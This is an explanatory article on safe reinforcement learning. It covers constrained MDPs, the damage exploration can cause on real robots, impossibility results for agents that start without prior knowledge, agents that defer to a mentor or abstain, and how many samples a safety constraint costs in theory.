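# Sample Efficiency and Prior Knowledge in Safe Reinforcement Learning

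## Reinforcement learning, hazards and the costs of learning safely

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. Researchers have used it to train programs that play Go, robots that walk and controllers for fusion plasmas. Much of that training took place in simulators, where mistakes do no physical damage, but on a real machine some trials do. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to keep that damage within limits, during learning and afterwards.

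Learning to stay within the limits requires knowledge of the hazards supplied beforehand, a very large amount of data, or experience of running into some of the hazards. Most methods combine the three and differ largely in how much they rely on each.

### A robot, a goal and some obstacles

A reinforcement learning problem might involve a small wheeled robot that has to cross a cluttered room to reach a goal. The program that steers the robot is the agent, and everything the program acts on, including the robot's own body, is the environment. Several times a second, the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number. Each exchange is an environment step, or sample, and researchers count data in these steps. A policy is a rule that assigns an action (or a probability for each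 action) to every state. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase the total reward. An episode is one run from a starting position until the robot reaches the goal, crashes or runs out of time, after which someone or something puts it back.

In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot of this kind in simulation. Its state consisted of laser range readings, the distance and direction of the goal, and the robot's current speeds. Its action was a forward speed of up to half a metre per second and a turning speed of up to 90 degrees per second. The reward was +10 for reaching the goal, −10 for a collision, and proportional to the progress made towards the goal at every other step. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps, and training lasted 50,000 steps. With the usual treatment of collisions, the trained policy reached the goal in 93% of test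 runs in its training environment and 74% in an unfamiliar one.

This agent learned that obstacles are bad only by hitting them and receiving a reward of −10. An agent that always took the action that had looked best so far would never learn about the others, so it has to explore by trying actions whose value it does not know. The simplest method, epsilon-greedy, picks a random action with some fixed probability and the best-looking action otherwise. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) uses a probability of about a quarter for one of the algorithms it runs on a small four-legged robot.

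### Why exploration does harm

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) identified safe exploration as one of five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. They pointed out that a bad action in a video game loses some points, whereas a robot helicopter may fly into the ground, and other machines may end up in states from which they cannot return. Engineers often hard-code a response to such dangers, such as a fixed routine that overrides the policy and makes the helicopter climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. This works if the designers know in advance everything that can go wrong, which is hard for a system that runs a power grid.

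The same paper gives an example of how a little prior knowledge can make learning safer. A person who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and it takes almost no knowledge of tigers to see which is safer. Amodei and colleagues listed remedies that include demonstrations, simulators, staying inside a region known to be safe, falling back on a trusted policy, and asking a human about risky actions. Ten years later, researchers are still working on all of these.

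The damage on real robots is mostly mundane. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) reports that one robot turned on the spot and swung the rear of its base into a cabinet, and another drove its elbow into a camera. Lupu and colleagues cut the opening phase of purely random actions from 5,000 steps to 2,000 (about four minutes), partly because random actions could damage the robot. A leg still broke during one experiment, though a missing screw may have contributed, and the repair took less than ten minutes. They had designed the robot to survive clumsy exploration and to be easy to repair, but few consequential systems have either property.

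### Separating harm from reward

The −10 for a collision puts harm and success on one scale, so somebody has to choose how much weight each gets. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) illustrates the difficulty with a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is low compared with the fare, the car earns more by driving recklessly. If the fine is very high, the agent may learn nothing useful, because it can avoid every fine by never moving. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the technical paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei behind that release, adds that no formula turns a desired level of safety into the right fine before training starts. It proposes choosing the acceptable amount of harm instead and letting the algorithm find the trade-off, as Lagrangian methods do by adjusting the fine during training.

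The formal version of this idea is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. A Markov decision process is the loop of states, actions and rewards described above, with the assumption that the chances of each next state depend only on the present state and action. A CMDP adds a second signal, the cost, which measures harm, and a safety budget $d$. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use the standard discounted form:

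$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[c_0+\gamma c_1+\gamma^2 c_2+\cdots\big]\le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, and $r_t=r(s_t,a_t)$ and $c_t=c(s_t,a_t)$ are the reward and the cost of taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ at step $t$. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all randomness in the starting state, the environment's response and the policy's choices. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later events count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a crash 100 steps from now counts about 37% as much as a crash now. Many papers use fixed-length episodes and omit the discount.

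Designers also have to decide what the cost measures. In Ray and colleagues' benchmark, the cost is 1 at every step where the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests a real remote-controlled race car that has to drive round a pile of tyres, and sets the cost equal to the kinetic energy lost in collisions. It sets the budget at 15 so that the car can touch an obstacle lightly without violating the constraint.

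### What an average allows

The constraint in the formula limits an average, and policies that behave very differently can have the same average. Suppose the wheeled robot's episodes last 200 steps, each step in contact with an obstacle has a cost of 1, there is no discounting, and the budget is 5. Policy A brushes a chair leg for five steps in every episode. Policy B touches nothing in 95 of 100 episodes, but in the other five it rams a cabinet and stays jammed against it for 100 steps. Both policies have an average cost of 5 per episode, which is within the budget.

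| Over 100 episodes | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per episode | 5 | 5 |
| Steps in contact | 500 | 500 |
| Episodes with any contact | 100 | 5 |
| Episodes that cost more than 5 | 0 | 5 |

Both policies satisfy the CMDP. Policy B has committed no violations if one counts in expectation, five if one counts per episode and 500 if one counts per step, and papers differ on which count they use. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "expectation myopia" for the weakness that lets a policy balance rare catastrophes against many safe runs. Testing can also miss this weakness, since someone who watches policy B for 20 episodes has about a 36% chance of seeing no crash.

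A stricter formulation applies the limit at every step. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) writes it as $h(s_t)\le 0$ for all $t\ge 0$, where $h$ is zero or negative only in safe states. For the robot, $h$ could be ten centimetres minus the distance to the nearest obstacle. Policies A and B both fail this test. This formulation is difficult to handle because the robot's position varies continuously and each state needs its own check, which turns one constraint into infinitely many.

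Between the two lies a limit on the probability that anything unsafe happens during an episode. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to express such a limit as a CMDP. Let an episode contain $T+1$ states and let $\delta$ be the tolerated probability. Each unsafe state costs $1-\delta/(T+1)$, each safe state costs $-\delta/(T+1)$, and the expected total must not exceed zero. Over a whole episode the subtracted terms add up to $\delta$, so the requirement is that the expected number of unsafe states be at most $\delta$. The probability of at least one unsafe state can never be larger than that expected number, so it too is at most $\delta$. (With discounting the result holds only approximately, and the error shrinks as $\gamma$ approaches 1.)

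For a tolerated crash probability of 1%, the robot's budget drops from 5 steps of contact per episode to 0.01. This is safe but conservative, because it rules out some policies that meet the 1% limit. For example, a policy that crashes in one episode out of 200 and stays in contact for ten steps each time has an expected contact of 0.05 steps per episode, five times the new budget.

### Safe at the end, or safe throughout

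The formula describes a single policy, but an agent runs many policies before it reaches the last one. If only the final policy has to satisfy the constraint, the agent may crash any number of times during training. Training-time safety requires every policy the robot executes, from the first episode on, to keep its expected cost within $d$. Vignola and colleagues point out that many CMDP algorithms ensure safety only once learning has converged. For Wendl and colleagues, the crux of safe exploration is that poor reward is tolerable during learning but poor safety is not. To measure safety during training, Ray and colleagues recommended reporting the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of environment steps, alongside the cost of the final policy.

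Safety during training can conflict with the safety of the finished policy. Wang and colleagues let their simulated robot continue after its first collision and reset the scene only after the second, which gave it more practice in difficult spots. The finished policy's success rate rose from 93% to 96% in the training environment and from 74% to 80% in the unfamiliar one. The extra collisions are harmless in a simulator but would damage a physical robot. *SafeExplorer* (2026) instead reduces simulated robots' falls during training without changing what the deployed policy can do.

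### How agents use their data

Algorithms also differ in what they learn from each step. A model-free method adjusts the policy, or an estimate of future reward, directly from experience. A model-based method also learns a dynamics model, a description of how actions change the state, and uses it to plan or to practise. This can make learning safer, because a crash predicted by the model does no damage. But the prediction may be wrong, so a method designed for safety has to track its epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that more data would remove. When Vignola and colleagues checked the safety constraint against only the model's average prediction, instead of against each of several plausible models, their agent broke the constraint in both simulated swing-up tasks they tried.

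An on-policy method learns from actions its current policy chose and can make little use of older data. An off-policy method stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly, whichever policy produced them, so it can also use logs and human demonstrations. This reuse usually reduces the number of environment steps needed. Lupu and colleagues trained their robot with on-policy SARSA(λ) and with off-policy Soft Actor-Critic, and it learned to walk in roughly an hour with each.

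### Four quantities to compare

Methods that otherwise have little in common can be compared by how many environment steps they use, how many violations occur during learning, how much prior knowledge people supply, and how much human labour they take.

Environment steps matter most on hardware. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), slow interaction, costly resets, wear and safety risks make large-scale random exploration in the physical world generally impractical. Step counts need careful interpretation because they depend on how often the agent acts. An hour on Lupu and colleagues' robot amounts to 30,000 steps for Soft Actor-Critic, which acted every 0.12 seconds, and 7,200 for SARSA(λ), which acted every half second. Violations also need careful interpretation, for the reasons in the table above.

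Prior knowledge is the easiest of the four to overlook. The robot learned to walk "from scratch" in an hour, but that hour doesn't include the experimenters' preparation. For SARSA(λ), they had first tried 100 parameter settings in a simulator, with ten random seeds each. They had also driven the robot around to measure the range of its sensor readings, and had hand-designed the leg movements the agent chose from.

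Human labour often goes unreported. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) describes a "human bottleneck" that limits how long training can run, because a supervisor who must watch constantly gets tired, reacts late and costs money. *Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026) shows that this labour can be measured. Telrandhe and Sharma logged the time, joint movement and human interventions for every attempt by a low-cost arm to move a cube into a tray or back out. Failures took up 27% of execution time under one scheduling rule and 36% under another (not a significant difference), and the second rule required twice as many interventions per success. The study covered only five sessions, and the arm's policies were fixed, so the figures describe practice without learning. The same accounting would work unchanged for a robot that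 learns.

Vignola and colleagues' experiment with a race car shows what a full account of safe learning includes. Before learning began, a safe but mediocre policy collected 25,000 steps of real driving, about seven minutes at 60 steps per second. The car then learned over 75 episodes in each of three repetitions, and average cost stayed within the budget throughout. The method also requires manual resets because it learns in episodes.

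### Kinds of prior knowledge

Some prior knowledge is unavoidable, because without assumptions about the environment nobody can certify any policy as safe. It comes in eight main forms.

- A cost function, or labels that mark hazardous states, defines what counts as harm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) treats the case in which both the cost function and the budget are unknown and have to be inferred from people's preferences.
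- A dynamics model predicts the result of an action before the agent takes it, and is most useful with a limit on how wrong it can be.
- A safe seed is a set of states known to be safe at the start, such as the air well above the ground for the quadcopter that Amodei and colleagues use as an example.
- Smoothness constants, usually Lipschitz constants, cap how fast something can change. If the wheeled robot moves one centimetre, its distance to the nearest fixed obstacle changes by at most one centimetre.
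- A safe baseline policy satisfies the constraint from the outset, though it may earn little reward.
- Logged data are records of earlier behaviour. In the offline setting, which *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts, the agent learns from a fixed set of them and tries no actions of its own.
- A simulator lets the agent crash for free, to the extent that it matches the real environment.
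- A supervisor is a person who vetoes actions, takes over the controls or rescues the robot.

One form of prior knowledge can sometimes be used to obtain another. Wendl and colleagues obtain their safe baseline policy from logged data or a simulator, and the theory of Vignola and colleagues allows a prior model from any source as long as its error can be bounded. A method that requires only a safe policy may therefore still depend on a good simulator to produce that policy.

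## Why an agent that knows nothing cannot be safe from the first step

An agent with none of these forms of prior knowledge can face a choice that no algorithm makes safe. Suppose a robot reaches a junction with two corridors that look the same. One is safe, the other ends in a drop that destroys the robot, and the robot has never entered either. If it stays where it is, it learns nothing about either corridor and collects none of the reward beyond the junction. If it goes forward, it must choose before it has any data on which corridor is safe. Swapping the two corridors gives a second world that looks identical up to that moment. Under any rule that sends the robot forward, even a random one, the robot is therefore destroyed with probability at least one half in at least one of the two worlds.

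With ten such independent junctions in a row, the robot's chance of getting through is $(1/2)^{10} = 1/1024$, or about 0.1%. If it knew that the safe corridor was always on the same side, it would have to guess only at the first junction and would get through half the time. With a sensor that was right at each junction 99% of the time, it would get through about 90% of the time. But somebody has to supply the sensor or the rule about sides, since the robot cannot check either without risking a wrong turn.

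An untried action might lead to high reward forever or low reward forever, so an agent that knows nothing can neither ignore it nor risk trying it. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

### Agents that try everything

The junctions are an artificial case, but Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that in a richer setting, too, a large class of agents cannot learn what they need while keeping the danger small. In their setting, the agent receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1 after each action. The environment can be anything whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. It never restarts, and what happens next may depend on the entire history.

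A modest standard for a learner in this setting is asymptotic optimality. Whatever the environment, the agent must eventually do as well as anyone could from the position it is then in:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big[V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\big]=0\quad\text{with probability 1, for every computable environment }\nu$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$, $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the expected discounted future reward of policy $\pi$, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and $V^{*}_{\nu}$ is the highest value any policy could achieve from the same history. (A weaker version requires only that the average gap shrink to zero.) An agent stuck in a trap where every action earns nothing meets this standard, because no policy can do better from inside the trap.

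The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment earns near-maximal reward forever, an assumption called No Heaven. It follows that an asymptotically optimal agent must carry out every computable plan infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. To see why, suppose the agent tries some plan $n$ times and then never again. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until attempt $n+1$ and gives the maximum reward forever after. The agent cannot rule out that environment from its data, and there it would miss the maximum forever, so it is not asymptotically optimal. For example, an asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump from a great height to test whether it could fly.

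Suppose some plan destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$ each time the agent tries it. The chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which for $\varepsilon = 0.001$ is 37% after 1,000 attempts and about 0.005% after 10,000. The agent escapes destruction only if, from some time on, no recognisable situation gives it any fixed chance of destroying itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world that cannot reach any fatal state has lost much of its normal ability to act. They deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined. Under the theorem, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible.

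Agents can avoid this by giving up asymptotic optimality. AIXI, an idealised agent that assigns a prior probability to every computable environment and maximises expected reward, may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified agent and two actions. Action A always gives a reward of 0.5. Action B gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or else never gives a reward, and the agent initially assigns "never" a probability of one half. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying B at the first step is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries B at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability it assigns to "never" rises to 102/103, and another try is no longer worth the lost reward. If B starts giving 1 at step 101, the agent will never find out. This caution is sensible, but Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) note in *Golden Handcuffs make safer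 AI agents* that AIXI's prior determines whether it avoids traps or heads into them.

### Ergodicity

Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning that any state can be reached from any other by following some policy. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, describe this informally as the assumption that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". An algorithm can then explore by favouring states it has rarely visited, since a bad choice only wastes time. Moldovan and Abbeel object that most physical systems would break before such exploration got far; a crashed helicopter, for example, cannot get back into the air on its own.

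Resetting the agent at the start of every episode has the same effect as ergodicity, as long as a reset is still possible. Asymptotic optimality also assumes the problem away, though less obviously, by comparing the agent only with the best it could still do from its present state. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and their co-authors point out that an agent in Hell counts as successful by this standard.

Moldovan and Abbeel proposed including the ability to return in the definition of safety. They call an exploration policy $\delta$-safe if, whenever someone recalls the agent, a return policy brings it back to its home state with probability at least $\delta$. The agent must be able to choose that return policy from its beliefs at the time. If it is certain that a way back exists but thinks the upper and lower routes are equally likely to be it, it has no safe return. Deciding whether any $\delta$-safe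 policy exists is NP-hard, so their algorithm enforces a stricter condition that it can compute efficiently but that allows less exploration. The method also needs beliefs that connect states, so that observing one patch of ground changes what the agent expects of the next. Without such connections, the agent could learn about a state only by entering it, as in the problem of the two corridors.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

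Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, that leaves all exploration to a mentor, which may be a person or a trusted policy. At each step Mentee estimates how much it would learn by handing control to the mentor for a while, and the higher the estimate, the more likely it is to do so. Since there is only a finite amount to learn, the probability of handing over falls to zero, and in the limit Mentee performs at least as well as its mentor.

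Mentee was tested on a 10×10 grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that took away 30 points at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The guarantee covers only exploration, so when Mentee acts on its own to earn reward, a wrong generalisation can still lead it to a fatal state.

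Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, dealt with that gap by making the agent pessimistic. It ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total probability reaches $\beta$. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. It defers to the mentor if the mentor might do much better, or if every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

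The safety proof relies on a special model for each catastrophe $E$ that has not yet happened. If the agent's set of models is rich enough, it includes one that matches the true environment until $E$ happens and predicts zero reward forever after. No observation before $E$ can refute this model, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never drops it, and any action that would cause $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero. The probability that the agent ever causes $E$ without the mentor is at most $(1-\beta)/w_E$, where $w_E$ is the prior probability of the special model. If $w_E$ is one in a million, lowering this bound to 1% requires $\beta = 0.99999999$.

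As long as the mentor would not cause $E$, the designers don't have to describe it and the mentor doesn't have to recognise it. The drawback is that the computation is intractable for all but very simple sets of models.

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent is simpler. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is large. After a long run of high rewards, the agent therefore expects that trying something new could gain it little and lose it a lot. A mentor takes over whenever the predicted value drops to $-1$ or below, and also at random times so that the agent can learn from it. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent's regret, meaning its shortfall against the best of its mentors, grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ steps, so the average shortfall goes to zero. They also proved that the agent's reward-seeking does not cause any simple, unprecedented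 event before a mentor has caused it.

However, the mentor's workload falls very slowly. In the analysed schedule, a stretch of mentor control begins with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$ and lasts $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, the mentor would choose about 70% of the actions around the millionth step and about a quarter around the billionth.

Worst-case reasoning can remove part of the dependence on a prior. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) includes a small problem where the world may be safe or contain a trap. The ordinary Bayesian agents start with either an accurate or a badly wrong probability that the world is risky, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent assigns no such probability and picks the action with the best guaranteed value. It still has to be told that risky worlds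 are possible and what they look like.

### Counting the questions

The agents above are mostly idealisations that reason over enormous sets of possible worlds. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, dropped Bayesian inference and studied a model in which one can count how often the agent must ask for help. In each of $T$ rounds the agent sees an input $x_t$ and either takes an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor, whose policy is $\pi^m$. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs therefore gives the probability of getting through all the rounds, and regret is the difference between the mentor's product and the agent's:

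$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

Because small risks add up over many rounds, Plaut and his co-authors require the total regret to go to zero as $T$ grows, while most learning theory requires this only of the average regret. They also want the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question to go to zero. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in reality it is possible to see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

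With so little feedback, the agent needs some way to carry an answer over from one input to another. The paper assumes "local generalization":

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

If the agent handles input $x$ with the action the mentor chose for $x'$, the added risk is at most $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $x'$. For example, a doctor's verdict on a 3 mm spot in an X-ray is a good guide to a similar spot of 3.1 mm.

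An agent's worst-case regret in the general problem goes to 1 if the number of questions it asks grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, even with a perfectly safe mentor and local generalization. This means that in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the range of inputs from 0 to 1 into equal sections, and a coin flip in each decides which of two actions is right, so a question in one section reveals nothing about the others. Each wrong action adds a risk of at most $L/2$ divided by the number of sections, but these small risks accumulate. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and $L=1$, at least 9,000 sections never receive a question, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of them. It therefore takes roughly 450,000 wrong actions with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each, and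 its probability of survival is about $e^{-11.25}$, or 1 in 77,000.

An agent can do better if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. The class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if the inputs are reasonably spread out. Both numbers measure how freely the policies in a class can fit arbitrary patterns. The coin flips are not in any such class, because they can produce every pattern and the number of sections keeps growing. The algorithm that Plaut, Zhu and Russell propose keeps mistakes rare by running Hedge, a standard method that puts weights on candidate policies and lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor. To keep the remaining mistakes small, the agent also asks for help whenever the input is far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. Both the total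 regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help then go to zero.

The 2024 paper left open whether such an agent could also earn high reward in an environment where its actions have lasting effects. The following year, Plaut and colleagues proved that it can, in Markov decision processes with irreversible dynamics, infinitely many states and no resets. Their regret compares the agent's whole run with the mentor's, so every step an agent spends in Hell adds to its regret. With an $n$-dimensional state, the number of questions the agent asks in $T$ steps grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 32,000 questions in a million steps for $n=1$ and about 530,000 for $n=10$.

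Although the paper describes its agent as starting with no prior knowledge, the agent can consult a mentor, knows which class of policies includes the mentor's, and can measure without error how far a new state is from earlier ones. The paper compares this last ability to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has yet built.

### Abstaining when there is no mentor

A mentor may be too expensive or absent. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. In each round the agent sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy is known to work on one fully familiar input, and its reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance from that input.

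An agent that always commits in the first round, much as standard algorithms begin by trying every option once, can have infinite expected regret if extremely unfamiliar inputs are common enough. No agent, however cautious, does well if every input lies at a distance $T$ from the familiar one, where $T$ is the number of rounds. At that distance, the policy might earn 1 per round or lose nearly $LT$. Testing it once could therefore lose about $LT$, while never testing it could forgo a total of $T$, and both losses grow in proportion to $T$.

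Cautious learning works between these extremes. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm always abstains beyond a distance of $\ln T$, which is about 14 for a million rounds. Within that distance, it divides the inputs into small cells and commits in each one until it has evidence that committing there does harm. Its average regret goes to zero for any fixed distribution of inputs. The agent still makes mistakes, but the limit on how fast the reward can change also limits how bad they are. The designers must supply $L$, the noise level, a policy that works on familiar inputs, and a way of doing nothing that is always safe. This last requirement can be met for a surgical robot that has not yet started an operation, but not for a helicopter in flight.

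### How far the impossibility results reach

All these negative results concern harm the agent cannot undo or make up for. Suppose the wrong corridors at the ten junctions only end in a wall, and somebody puts the robot back after each bump. The robot will bump into five walls on average and ten at most, after which it knows the whole route. An agent with no prior knowledge can learn in this environment, but it is not safe from the first step if a single bump breaks the constraint, because the argument about the corridors applies to any violation the agent cannot foresee, whether or not it is fatal. A safety budget of ten bumps would be enough for the whole learning process, but knowing in advance that ten is the maximum is itself prior knowledge of the environment.

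Cohen and colleagues' theorem also applies only to agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. Engineers can rule out nearly all of them. For example, they know that a table leg will not start to dispense endless reward the thousandth time a robot hits it, and an agent built with that knowledge has no reason to keep hitting it. The theorem gives no time limit for the destruction, which could come long after the robot has been retired. Simple exploration rules such as epsilon-greedy are not asymptotically optimal in general environments, so the theorem does not cover them, but picking random actions near a drop is still dangerous.

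Cohen and colleagues argue that the difficulty is fundamental because the real world is neither fully observable nor limited to finitely many states. They do not expect advances in AI to remove it. This seems right for agents in open-ended settings, where designers can't list what to exclude. For a machine with a narrow task and well-understood physics, the theorem matters much less than the simple argument about the corridors.

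Researchers who work on such machines accept that argument. Vignola and colleagues, whose method learned to drive the race car, write that without prior knowledge safety is "generally ill-posed". They assume a prior model with bounded error, and that at least one policy stays below the safety budget by some margin in every world consistent with that model.

### Assumptions that make safe learning possible

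The argument about the corridors has four premises, and the assumptions found in the literature each remove one of them.

| Premise | What removes it |
|---|---|
| A wrong choice is permanent | Ergodicity, or a reset after every episode |
| The choices look alike | Advance knowledge of the hazards or the constraint |
| The agent must gamble or learn nothing | A safe policy, a safe set of states to start from, or a safe way to abstain |
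| Only trying an action reveals its effects | A mentor, or a known similarity between states |

Most methods need more than one of these. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), for instance, combines a starting set of safe points with a requirement that the agent can always get back. A mentor and a similarity measure are not enough if the mentor's policy can follow any pattern, as in the coin-flip example. Another result of Plaut, Zhu and Russell is that a mentor and a learnable class of policies are not enough without local generalization. Being able to abstain does not help an agent learn if every input is too unfamiliar to risk testing.

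A known safe policy has similar limits. Liaw and Plaut observe that methods that use one to avoid all violations generally also assume a cap on the harm from a single step and a known margin by which the policy satisfies the constraint. The agent can use both to work out how often it can explore without violating the constraint. A smaller margin gives weaker guarantees.

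## How many samples a safety constraint costs in theory

Even where such assumptions make safe learning possible, it may take a lot of data. The sharpest results are for CMDPs with finitely many states and actions. Many of these results start from a setting without danger, in which the learner has a generative model, a simulator it can query at any state and action. Each query returns one next state, drawn with the environment's true probabilities, and counts as one sample.

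A learner with a generative model does not need to explore. To find out what happens when the wheeled robot turns left at the top of a staircase, it puts the simulator in that state and tries the turn, whereas a real robot would first have to drive there. The number of queries therefore measures how much data the learner needs to know the environment well enough, but not how hard each state is to reach.

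### Relaxed and strict feasibility

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, worked out how many queries a learner needs for two different goals. Under relaxed feasibility, the policy it returns must earn an expected reward within $\varepsilon$ of the best that the constraint allows, and its expected cost may exceed the safety budget $d$ by at most $\varepsilon$. Under strict feasibility, the reward may still fall short by $\varepsilon$, but the expected cost may not exceed $d$ at all. Leaving out constants and logarithms, these numbers of samples are enough:

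$$N_{\text{relaxed}}\approx\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\qquad\qquad N_{\text{strict}}\approx\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\zeta^2\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Reward and cost lie between 0 and 1 at each step, so the discounted total of each is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, and $\varepsilon$ is an error on that scale. The Slater constant $\zeta$ is the margin by which the safest policy satisfies the constraint, which equals $d$ minus the lowest expected cost any policy can achieve. Both guarantees hold with a probability chosen in advance, which affects the number of samples only through a logarithm.

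The relaxed formula matches the known minimum for problems with no constraint, so the constraint adds essentially nothing to the data requirement if a small violation is tolerable. Strict feasibility requires more samples, and in the worst case no algorithm can avoid this. To prove it, Vaswani and his co-authors constructed a family of $SA+1$ environments with the same layout and slightly different transition probabilities. Any algorithm that reliably meets the strict goal has to distinguish between them, which takes as many samples as the strict formula gives, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

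Their own algorithm queries every state and action equally often and builds a dynamics model from the observed frequencies. It then solves the CMDP inside that model, with a slightly larger budget for the relaxed goal and a slightly smaller one for the strict goal. To do this, it uses a primal-dual method, a type also common in practice, which alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the weight on the cost.

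### Why a narrow margin is expensive

The smaller budget explains where $\zeta$ comes from. Any estimate of a policy's cost is slightly off, so a learner that must not exceed $d$ has to aim for $d-\Delta$, with $\Delta$ at least as large as the estimation error. Aiming lower costs reward. Suppose the best policy uses up the whole budget. To bring the expected cost down by $\Delta$, the agent can run the safest policy, which stays $\zeta$ below the budget, in a fraction $\Delta/\zeta$ of its runs. Each such run loses at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ of reward, so the average loss is at most

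$$\frac{\Delta}{\zeta(1-\gamma)}$$

To keep this loss below $\varepsilon$, the learner must keep $\Delta$ to at most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$ and estimate costs at least that accurately. The number of samples grows with the inverse square of the permitted error. Replacing $\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$ in the relaxed formula gives exactly the strict one.

In an environment with 100 states, 4 actions and $\gamma=0.9$, total reward and total cost each range from 0 to 10. With $\varepsilon=1$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, meeting the relaxed goal takes $400/0.1^3 = 4\times10^5$ samples, or 1,000 per state-action pair. With $\zeta=1$ as well, meeting the strict goal takes $400/0.1^5 = 4\times10^7$ samples, which is more by a factor of $1/((1-\gamma)^2\zeta^2) = 100$.

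| Slater constant $\zeta$ | Permitted error in the cost | Samples for the strict goal | Ratio to the relaxed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | $4\times10^5$ | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | $1.6\times10^6$ | 4 |
| 1 | 0.1 | $4\times10^7$ | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | $4\times10^9$ | 10,000 |

The ratio falls to 1 only when $\zeta$ takes its largest possible value, 10. The budget is then as large as the highest cost any policy could incur, so the constraint rules nothing out. Any constraint that does rule out some policies makes the strict goal require more samples than the relaxed one.

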